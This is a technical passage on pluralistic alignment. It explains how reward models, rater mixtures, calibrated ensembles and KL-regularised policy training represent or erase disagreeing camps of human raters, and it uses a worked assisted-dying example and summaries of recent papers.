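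The risk-averse rule suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm better than a moral dispute. In the assisted-dying example, 40% of raters value the firm yes (A) at 0 and 60% value the firm no (B) at 0, so both have a lower end of 0. The compromise (C) has a lower end of 0.8 in version one and 0.2 in version two. The rule therefore ranks C first in both versions, even though C has the lowest average utility in version two.

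### Distributions with two peaks

A normal distribution has only one peak, so the mean-and-variance form cannot represent two preference modes. In the example, 60% of raters value A at 1 and 40% value it at 0, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation peaks at 0.6, a value no rater gives A. The categorical form can represent the split by putting 60% of the probability on 1 and 40% on 0.

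In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues proposed a way to learn a score distribution of any shape, using a technique from image generators. During training, they add random noise to a known score, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy score and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may cluster around one value or several.

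Wang and colleagues say that earlier distributional models cannot represent several peaks. This is true of models that use a normal distribution, but models that use fixed bins or a list of quantiles can show two peaks if the grid is fine enough. The paper's more specific objections to these models are that bins are coarse and that estimated quantiles can end up in the wrong order.

The main version learned from 569,000 responses with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 across the benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-valued model and 64.1 for a quantile model with the same data and underlying language model. A model that uses normal distributions reached 66.1, so the ability to represent several peaks does not seem to matter much for these benchmarks, which use the mean of the sampled scores. The policy-training experiment also used the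 mean, and the resulting chatbot scored 74.8 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two single-valued reward models.

The comparison with repeated human ratings is more relevant to camps. For each response in HelpSteer2, the researchers measured how far the diffusion model's distribution of helpfulness scores was from the ratings several people gave. The average distance was 0.80 on the five-point scale, against 1.03 for a method that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model was better than that method on one measure of distance and slightly worse on two others.

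Wang and colleagues also counted how often the model's helpfulness scores split into separate groups. This happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both high and low ratings. The share rises with human disagreement, as it should, but the model's scores often split where people nearly agree, and they don't split for more than a third of the polarised responses. With so few ratings per response, some of the apparent polarisation must also be due to chance.

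A second version learned from 273,000 pairwise choices, and its peaks would be harder to interpret. Choices come without scores, so the researchers assigned a target of +½ to the chosen response and −½ to the rejected one. A response that wins some comparisons and loses others therefore gets both targets, whatever the reason for the split. In the assisted-dying example, C wins half its comparisons, so half its targets would be +½ and half −½, even though every rater gives it the same value. A second term in the loss rewards correct ordering and may shift the scores, but it contains no information about camps either.

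### Why separate distributions cannot show camps

Suppose a categorical model has learned the correct score distribution for each of three responses about assisted dying. 60% of raters give A a score of 1 and the rest give it 0, 40% give B a score of 1 and the rest give it 0, and everyone gives C the same score between 0 and 1. The model predicts comparisons by drawing the scores of two responses independently, as if a rater's opinion of A had no bearing on the same rater's opinion of B.

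| Raters who value at 1 | True share | Share if A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| B but not A | 40% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Both | 0% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Neither | 0% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |

In this picture, 48% of raters are tied between A and B, but no such raters exist. The predicted win rate of A over B still matches the observed 60% exactly, because it is the 36% who prefer A plus half of the 48% who are tied. The predictions for C are also right. The loss is already as low as it can be, so more comparisons of this kind would not correct the picture.

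The error would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether showing both answers would satisfy everyone. Every rater values at least one of A and B at 1, but the independent distributions imply that only 76% do.

Distributions other than the correct ones can also fit the win rates. For example, 60% of raters could value A above both other responses and 40% could value it below both, while almost everyone values B and C nearly the same, with small variations that put C ahead 60% of the time. All three win rates would again be 60%. A model that learned these distributions would show a dispute about A and near-agreement about B, the response that most raters actually rank last.

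Camps appear in the joint distribution of values across responses, which describes how one person's opinions of different responses go together. A separate distribution for each response omits this information, even if it has several peaks. The diffusion model produces scores on several qualities jointly, but only for one response at a time.

One way to link a rater's opinions of different responses is to give all raters the same reward function but let the strength of their preferences vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a random strength and averages the predicted choice over a learned distribution of strengths. With one small language model, this raised aggregate performance by 11.2 points compared with direct preference optimisation. However, because the strength is always positive, the model can represent stronger and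 weaker preferences for the same response but not raters who prefer the other one.

### Fitting one reward function for each camp

A mixture of reward functions allows opposite leanings. It consists of $K$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that add up to one. Each rater belongs to one of $K$ camps, but the data do not say which. If $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that rater $h$ made, the probability of everyone's choices is

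$$\prod_{h}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big).$$

The inner product models all of a rater's choices with the same reward function, so the model uses the connection between that rater's opinions, which separate distributions lack.

Developers usually fit such a mixture by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps until the results stop changing. In the expectation step, they hold the reward functions fixed and calculate how likely each rater is to belong to each camp. In the maximisation step, they refit each camp's reward function, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that camp. They also set each camp's weight to the average of these probabilities across raters.

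Suppose there are two equally weighted camps, and each camp's current reward function gives an 80% chance to every choice typical of that camp and 20% to the opposite choice. After one choice typical of camp 1, a rater belongs to camp 1 with probability 80%. After three such choices, the probability is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If the third choice goes the other way, the probability is 80% again. Several answers from one person therefore assign raters to camps much more reliably than one answer does.

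*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that assigns each rater entirely to the group whose reward function best explains their choices. It then trains a policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. The method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, and developers must set the number of groups in advance.

To test it, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the raters, with different instructions for each of two groups. They mixed 30 simulated raters from each group and set the program to find two groups. After four rounds, it had put every rater in the right group on all three datasets. The accuracy of a single reward model depended on the relative size of the groups. When they were equal, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the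 majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

These experiments show that the method can separate two clear camps when there are exactly two, but not how it would handle people whose views vary by degrees. A program set to find two camps will always return two, even if that means splitting a continuous range of opinion in the middle. Developers can fit one, two, three or more reward functions and compare how well each mixture predicts held-out choices. This is sensible, but if two reward functions predict better than one, that doesn't prove there are two camps, because two points also approximate a broad range of opinion better than one does.

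Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO applies the same alternation to policies. It estimates the types of rater and fits a policy for each type directly, without separate reward functions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* objects that expectation–maximisation adds considerable complexity and has no guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions. The procedure can settle on a local optimum rather than the best fit, so the starting point can affect which types it finds.

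*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) does not link a rater's answers to each other. Its expectation step estimates which of $K$ reward functions produced each separate comparison. The mixture weights can vary with the prompt, so two viewpoints could have equal weight on assisted dying while one has most of the weight on grammar. The paper includes a convergence theorem for the alternating procedure, but the procedure can converge without finding the real camps. As with the mixture fitted to the Moral Machine data, the components represent shares of choices, not of people.

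### Giving each rater a position

Other methods let preferences vary from rater to rater without sorting people into a fixed number of camps. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each rater by a short list of unobserved numbers, $z$. An encoder network reads some of the rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution for $z$. A decoder network then gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y,z)$, so the same response can score well for one rater and badly for another. Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded choices probable. After training, a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates that user's $z$, and the decoder supplies a personal reward function.

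The method requires several comparisons from each rater, marked as coming from the same person. Developers choose how many numbers $z$ contains, but not the number of camps. The raters' positions should form clusters if camps exist, and can spread out evenly if views vary by degrees. This makes the method better than a fixed mixture for deciding whether camps exist, although the training term that pulls all positions towards one standard distribution may blur the gap between clusters.

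Poddar and colleagues tested the method in three simulated robotics settings and two language tasks with conflicting users. They found that it could encode the different preferences and adapt to a particular user, and that choosing the questions carefully reduced the number a new user had to answer. They also point out that because a comparison provides information only about the difference between two scores, the learned rewards may be much larger for some users than for others. A policy trained on all users together would then, for no good reason, be affected most by those with the largest rewards.

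A more serious problem is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same $z$ for every user and the decoder learns not to use it, so the model again produces a single average reward. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a decoder that gives $z$ more influence on the score when a user's choices show a clear preference and less when they do not.

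PAL, a method from 2025, places responses in a space and gives each rater an ideal point there. It assumes that a response is worth less to the rater the further it lies from that point. Developers choose a small number of prototype points, and each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of them. Learning a rater's weights requires several answers from that person.

On a line with B at −1, C at 0 and A at +1, a rater whose ideal is +0.8 ranks the responses A, C, B, and one whose ideal is −0.8 ranks them B, C, A. A rater halfway between them puts C first. Two prototypes can therefore describe either two camps or any number of people spread out between the two positions, so the existence of two prototypes is not evidence of a gap between camps. No rater on this line ranks C, the compromise, last, so representing people who do requires at least one more dimension.

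*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that does not need rater identities during training. The method represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may like what another dislikes. A new user answers some questions, and the method weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers. The weighted combination is the user's reward function.

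This seems to conflict with the proof by Ge and colleagues that one anonymous comparison per rater does not reveal how raters' preferences vary. The conflict disappears on a closer look at the calculation. If $d$ is the difference between a chosen and a rejected option, principal component analysis uses the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]-\mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[d]^{\top}.$$

Reversing a rater's choice changes $d$ to $-d$, which leaves $dd^{\top}$ the same. The choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference. If two equal camps always choose in opposite ways, that average is zero and the choices have no effect. The directions mainly show how the options differ, and a person's own answers later determine where that person stands along them. If most responses in a language dataset differ in length, the first direction would probably be length, even if the raters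 disagree deeply about euthanasia.

The method performed well in its own tests, which used simulated driving and robot tasks but no language. Each simulated user cared about one goal, such as reaching a particular target. In a task with four targets, the anonymous version predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 54.7% for a single reward model and 52.0% for variational preference learning, which had access to rater identities. But good predictions did not always lead to good behaviour. In a kitchen task with four possible goals, the anonymous version predicted 72% of choices, but robots trained on its rewards succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. With rater identities, the figures were 78% and 66%. Kalra and colleagues choose the number of directions by trying several values and comparing the results, which they name as a limitation.

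### Ensembles that reproduce win rates

When identities are missing, developers can also represent disagreement without trying to recover who holds which view. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the observed win rates. They argue that people's preferences depend too much on context for fixed groups to be reliable, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Each reward function represents a coherent viewpoint that no particular person needs to hold. Developers could train one policy for each reward function, then show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random.

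An ensemble consists of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that add up to one. For two responses, let $p^*$ be the share of raters who prefer the first, and let $\hat p$ be the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher:

$$\hat p=\sum_{j\,:\,r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)} w_j.$$

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$, over prompts and pairs of responses from the base model, is at most ε. Only the sign of the gap between two scores matters, not its size. For the assisted-dying prompt, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.6 to a reward function that ranks the responses A, C, B and weight 0.4 to one that ranks them B, C, A. The best single reward function gives $\hat p=1$ where the true share is 0.6, a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 on every pair.

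How many reward functions does good calibration require? The proof is much like the reasoning behind an opinion poll. Draw $k$ raters at random and give each one's reward function the weight $1/k$. For any pair of responses, the share of the sample that prefers the first has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

Since the error averages at most $1/(4k)$ over all possible samples, at least one sample has an error no larger than that. An ensemble of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions, rounded up, is therefore always enough to keep the average squared error to at most $\varepsilon$. For an average squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 reward functions are enough. This number does not depend on how many raters, prompts or responses there are.

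This proves that a good small ensemble exists, but developers can't build it by drawing raters, because they never observe anyone's complete reward function. For one prompt with $m$ responses, some ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ reward functions is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches every win rate exactly, provided that the win rates came from a real population of rankings. That is 46 reward functions for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always find one from the win rates alone, assuming P ≠ NP. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any population could produce a given table of win rates. It could then efficiently solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

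In practice the researchers approximate the solution by adding one reward function at a time. They train the first to match the shares of raters who preferred each response. They then train the next to match the remaining error, $p-\hat p$, on every pair, and adjust all the weights to minimize the total error. They repeat this for a set number of steps or until the error on held-out data stops falling, which gives a practical way to choose the size of the ensemble. The data must include several raters' judgements of each pair, but need not record which rater gave which.

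On the assisted-dying prompt, the first reward function would rank the responses A, C, B. It overstates support for the winner of every pair by 40 percentage points, which leaves an error of −0.4 on each pair. These errors push the second reward function towards the reverse ranking. The best weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the procedure finds the two camps in this simple case.

Halpern and colleagues fitted eight reward functions to each of four datasets, starting from a language model with eight billion parameters. Three of the datasets used human raters: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a smaller set of 3,217 pairs of Reddit post summaries, with an average of 7.6 raters per pair. The fourth, PersonalLLM, used ten existing reward models instead of human raters and had 263,256 pairs. On all four, an ensemble of two to four reward functions had a lower error on new prompts than the best possible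 single deterministic reward function, which always predicts the majority preference. The improvement levelled off at about six reward functions.

A single deterministic reward function is a weak baseline for that comparison because it can only output 0 or 1 for each pair, so it does badly wherever raters disagree. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also outputs probabilities, and in the assisted-dying example its average squared error is only about 0.001, compared with 0.16 for the deterministic function. The advantage of an ensemble is that it provides several complete viewpoints to train policies on, but the experiment does not test whether those viewpoints are realistic.

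Having few raters also makes the measured error overstate how far an ensemble is from the truth. If the true share is 60% and four people judge each pair, the observed share differs from the true one by chance, with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. Even a perfect ensemble would appear to have this error on average. The researchers show that this adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't affect which ensemble is best.

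To see whether the reward functions differed, the researchers had each of them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, many on controversial topics. The rankings were clearly different, but the top responses were fairly similar. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses of five reward functions all took a cautious, neutral position and varied mostly in length and emphasis. Halpern and colleagues describe this as meaningful variation without "mutually contradictory extremes". The lack of contradiction is a weakness for representing moral camps, since opposed camps would be expected to favour contradictory answers. The responses may be as much the cause as the reward functions, because a reward function can't favour a firm yes or no if all 100 responses are cautious.

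### Calibrated ensembles and the real camps

Many different ensembles can reproduce the same win rates. Halpern and colleagues accept this, citing earlier proofs that anonymous comparisons do not determine the distribution of raters' preferences, and aim for any calibrated ensemble. But the choice of ensemble can have large effects. In all three rows of the table, A beats B, A beats C and C beats B by 60% to 40%.

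| Rankings and their weights | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps: A, C, B (60%); B, C, A (40%) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Scattered: all six rankings, as in the earlier example | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Three reward functions: C, A, B (40%); B, A, C (40%); A, C, B (20%) | 20% | 40% | 40% |

If the real population consists of the two camps, the third row is still a perfectly calibrated ensemble. But if a developer trained one policy on each of its reward functions, the policies favouring the compromise would have a total weight of 40%, although no rater ranks it first, and those favouring the first choice of 60% of raters would have a weight of only 20%. The staged procedure can also make the opposite mistake, because it uses only win rates and would return the same two opposed camps if the real population were scattered. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching win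 rates on pairs of responses does not guarantee the right share of first choices among larger sets, and suggest asking raters to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

Because the measure squares the error, it also gives little weight to small groups. If 5% of raters disagree with everyone else about a pair, an ensemble that leaves them out has a squared error of only 0.05² = 0.0025 on that pair. Leaving out a group of 40% gives a squared error of 0.16, which is 64 times as large. A procedure that stops when further improvements become small may therefore never add a reward function for the smaller group.

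Halpern and colleagues also propose removing reward functions that are far from mainstream opinion, since these might endorse behaviour that most raters would strongly reject. They define a reward function's disagreement score as the chance that it contradicts a random rater on a random pair. An outlier is a reward function whose score exceeds $c$ times the lowest achievable score plus $(c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Developers choose $c$, which must be at least 2. Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers make up at most $1/(c-1)$ of the total weight, and that developers can remove them all and still have an ensemble with error at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+1/(c-1))^2$.

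Suppose $c=5$ and a perfectly calibrated ensemble represents two camps that disagree on every pair, with 85% of raters in one and 15% in the other. The majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 15%, the lowest achievable. The minority's score is 85%, above the limit of 5 × 15% = 75%, so its reward function counts as an outlier. Removing it eliminates the minority camp from the ensemble but raises the error only from 0 to 0.0225. The procedure in the proof removes even more, since it discards the most deviant reward functions up to a quarter of the total weight, whether or not they are outliers, so it would also remove a camp of 20%.

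The 40% camp in the assisted-dying example could never count as an outlier, because its disagreement score is 60% and the limit is at least 80% (twice 40%). The rule therefore removes views that are rare and very different from the majority's, regardless of whether they are dangerous. A developer who wants to exclude harmful viewpoints but keep small moral minorities would have to examine what each reward function favours before deleting it.

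## How policy training removes modes that the data contained

Training a policy on a single reward model can discard far more disagreement than fitting the reward model did. In the assisted-dying example, the fitted rewards are +0.27 for the firm yes (A), 0 for the compromise (C) and −0.27 for the firm no (B). These gaps are small enough that the reward model still predicts a rater would choose B over A 37% of the time, but after ordinary training, the policy may hardly ever produce B.

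### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\Big].$$

The best policy has a simple form. Let

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)+\beta\ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

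$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Dividing its value for one response by its value for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

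Suppose the base model gives A, C and B a third of the answers each, and β is 0.1. The exponential factors are $e^{2.7}\approx 14.9$ for A, 1 for C and $e^{-2.7}\approx 0.067$ for B. Dividing each factor by their sum gives A 93% of the trained model's answers, C 6% and B 0.4%, although 40% of raters put B first.

| | A (firm yes) | C (compromise) | B (firm no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' first choices | 60% | 0% | 40% |
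| Policy, β = 10 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| Policy, β = 1 | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| Policy, β = 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Policy, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | about 2 in a trillion | about 4 in 10²⁴ |

No value of β reproduces the raters' first choices. A large β only returns the policy to the base model's proportions, which need not resemble anyone's opinions. With this base model, B never gets more than a third of the answers, and C always gets more than B.

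If the base model produces only two responses, and produces them equally often, the policy's odds are the win-rate odds raised to the power 1/β. A 60% majority has odds of 1.5 to 1, which at β = 0.1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the majority's response 98% of the time. At β = 0.01, a 51% majority gives the same 98%. Preference collapse is this concentration of the policy on the majority's favoured response, far beyond the majority's share of raters.

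### Two causes of collapse, and a third in practice

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio formula to argue that the objective's optimal policy is usually a collapsed one, so collapse would occur even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation.

One cause is that reward differences affect probabilities exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if the base model produced two responses equally often, one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

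The other cause applies when two responses have equal rewards. The exponential factor is then 1, so the responses keep their base-model proportions whatever the value of β. If the base model rarely expresses a view, giving that view the same reward as its rival doesn't make it more common relative to the rival.

When both rewards and base probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. Suppose the base model is cautious and gives A 20%, C 70% and B 10%. With β = 1, the trained policy answers with C 67% of the time and A 25%. With β = 0.1, it answers with A 81% of the time and C 19%. B stays below 10% in both cases. A and C are equally likely when β is about 0.22. A technical setting can therefore determine whether most users get the compromise (C) or the firm yes (A).

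In practice, training can narrow a policy more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimal policy would produce the two numbers in the same proportions as the base model. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, these trained policies were narrower than the optimum.

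Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a model that learns by gradually increasing its average reward, with no KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Policy training gives a larger push to outcomes that already occur more often. Suppose two outcomes each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 60% and 30%, while a third earns 0 and has a probability of 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.1. Each push is the advantage times the probability, which gives 0.06 and 0.03, so the gap between the two outcomes widens even though they are equally good.

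Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that collapse is inevitable with or without a KL penalty. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the expected drift disappears. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, and the optimal policy is then the closed-form one above. Their equation is better evidence of how training reaches a collapsed policy than of whether it must reach one.

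Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, offer another explanation. They attribute collapse to the standard "reverse" form of the KL divergence, which tends to settle on one peak of a target distribution, and recommend approximating the "forward" form, which penalises a policy for missing any peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this common view holds for models too simple to represent several peaks, such as a single bell curve. A language model can represent many peaks, so what matters is whether the target has them. In the assisted-dying example, using the forward penalty at β = 0.1 would give A 83%, C 11% and B 6%. That is less extreme, but the minority's answer is still rare and less common than the compromise.

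The KL penalty does not guarantee that a policy will avoid collapse, although some researchers present it as a safeguard. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the best policy gives every response a probability above zero, provided the base model does. This follows directly from the closed form, since an exponential is never zero. But the proof does not support the paper's further conclusion that the policy can't collapse onto a few responses. At β = 0.01, B's probability is above zero but so small that nobody would expect to see B in a trillion conversations.

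### Matching the reward model's own choices

One response to collapse is to ask for a policy that reproduces the reward model's predictions instead of exaggerating them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. The policy should satisfy

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}},$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two responses to any number. For any pair, the ratio of the policy's probabilities equals the odds that the reward model predicts.

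To find a training objective with this optimum, they replace the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ of a response's probability, and maximise $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$ over probabilities that add up to one. At the optimum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires $r_i=\ln\pi_i+\text{constant}$. Combining the two conditions gives

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\ln\pi+\text{constant}.$$

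The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating and dividing by $\pi$ yields

$$R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is $-\ln\pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across answers. Preference matching therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with the entropy weight fixed at one. The standard objective gives the same result only if β is 1 and the base model gives all responses the same probability.

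In the assisted-dying example, preference matching yields about 43% A, 33% C and 25% B. This is much closer to the raters than 93%, 6% and 0.4%, but it doesn't match their first choices, which are 60% A, 0% C and 40% B. A third of the answers are a compromise that nobody ranks first. Policy training that uses only the fitted reward can't correct this, because fitting the reward already removed the modes. For preference matching to give C no answers, the reward model would have to predict that C loses every comparison, but C wins half of them.

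Xiao and colleagues stress that policy training introduces bias even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly. Earlier researchers, such as Chakraborty and colleagues, instead blamed the use of a single reward. The example has both problems. Fitting one reward turns 60/0/40 into 43/33/25 at best, and policy training with a small β then turns that into 93/6/0.4.

Preference matching also works poorly on real text, because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless and the entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, an older language model, it produced gibberish. Its perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence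 between the policy and the reward model's choice probabilities was then 41% lower than with standard training for OPT-1.3B (0.68 against 1.16) and 29% lower for Llama-2-7B (1.57 against 2.23). These figures measure agreement with the reward model, not with people.

Among natural responses, the entropy term still favours views that people can phrase in many ways. If the firm "no" had four wordings with a reward of −0.27 each, and the other rewards stayed the same, preference matching would give it 57% of the answers instead of 25%.

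### Remedies that change the target

Other methods train the policy toward a different target. Researchers have tested most of them on puzzles, molecules and creative tasks, where many solutions are good and developers want variety, so the measured gains are weak evidence of how the methods would handle moral views.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation. The developer chooses a threshold τ for a good response and picks as the anchor $z$ the good response that the base model is most likely to produce. Every response that scores at least τ then gets the new reward

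$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big).$$

Substituting this into the closed form cancels the base model's preferences, so all good responses become equally likely. When the task was to write 1 or 2, many runs learned to produce both numbers almost equally often. On creative questions, the average number of distinct answers was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the type of KL penalty, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for two standard methods. But the average distance in meaning between answers did not improve.

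When raters form opposed camps, the result depends on the threshold τ. If τ is low enough to include all three responses about assisted dying, each gets a third of the answers. If τ is 0, A and C get nearly half each and B gets almost none. Although 40% of raters prefer B, it has the lowest reward, so raising the threshold excludes it first.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by how often the policy currently produces it. Common outcomes no longer get larger updates for being common, and training has a balance point at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, adding this scaling to the standard method raised the share of solutions the trained model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%.

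Inverse probability scaling suits rewards with a natural zero, such as a score for correctness. Rewards fitted to comparisons don't have one, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, adding 0.27 to the three rewards gives A 67%, C 33% and B nothing, while adding 10 gives each response about a third. The method also requires counting how often each outcome occurs. Two free-text answers are almost never identical, so someone would have to decide which answers express the same view.

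*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned training, in which the model answers each prompt six times under instructions such as "You are role 1". A response earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. After training, users can request several roles to get varied answers or omit the role to get a single ordinary one.

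For one eight-billion-parameter model, the average distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, and accuracy on seven general tests rose from 63% to 73%. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before. But the roles are arbitrary numbers that the training never connects to raters, so no role has to represent the 40% who oppose assisted dying. The model could also earn the bonus by giving six compromises, each argued differently.

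Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set a target for viewpoints directly. The developer specifies the share $q(s)$ of answers that should express each viewpoint $s$, and training adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from these shares. If $p_0(s)$ is the viewpoint's share under ordinary training, its share under the new optimum is proportional to

$$p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

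Within each viewpoint, responses keep the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given them. Suppose the target split on assisted dying is 60% A and 40% B, and β is 0.1. B gets only 5% of the answers with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 29% with a weight of 0.9, so a weak penalty does little to counter strong reward pressure.

In a preliminary test, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of one cultural value while setting a target for a different value. The model moved towards the rewarded side of the first value and closer to the target on the second. The target comes from the developer, not the reward, so this method can restore a mode that reward fitting erased, but only if the developer already knows that the mode exists and how common it should be.

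### Measuring what models lose

Evidence of narrowing is older than these explanations. According to Xiao and colleagues, Santurkar and others found in 2023 that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. Other early studies measured how varied models' outputs were, but not which views they expressed. Newer work makes it easier to distinguish between losses of variety in wording, meaning and viewpoint.

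*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, at different stages of training. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks. Variety of wording stayed stable or increased after training, while variety of meaning fell sharply, so a test that counts different words would miss the loss. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.32 for the base model, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the two main finished models. In story writing, one of these two finished models scored higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80, up from 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20, down from 0.54).

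Much of the loss came before any training on preferences. The model that learned to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning when it learned to imitate example answers, which came from only two other models. Direct preference optimisation removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning then restored 4%. The other model, which learned from more varied examples, lost 38% through imitation, 23% through preference optimisation and 5% through reinforcement learning. The closed-form policy therefore explains only part of the narrowing in finished models, because it takes the starting model as given, and that model has often already narrowed.

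The reasoning model's loss was especially large, at 78%, on prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a base model's answers vary partly because some are off topic or incoherent. On coding and maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones, but questions about values have no answer key.

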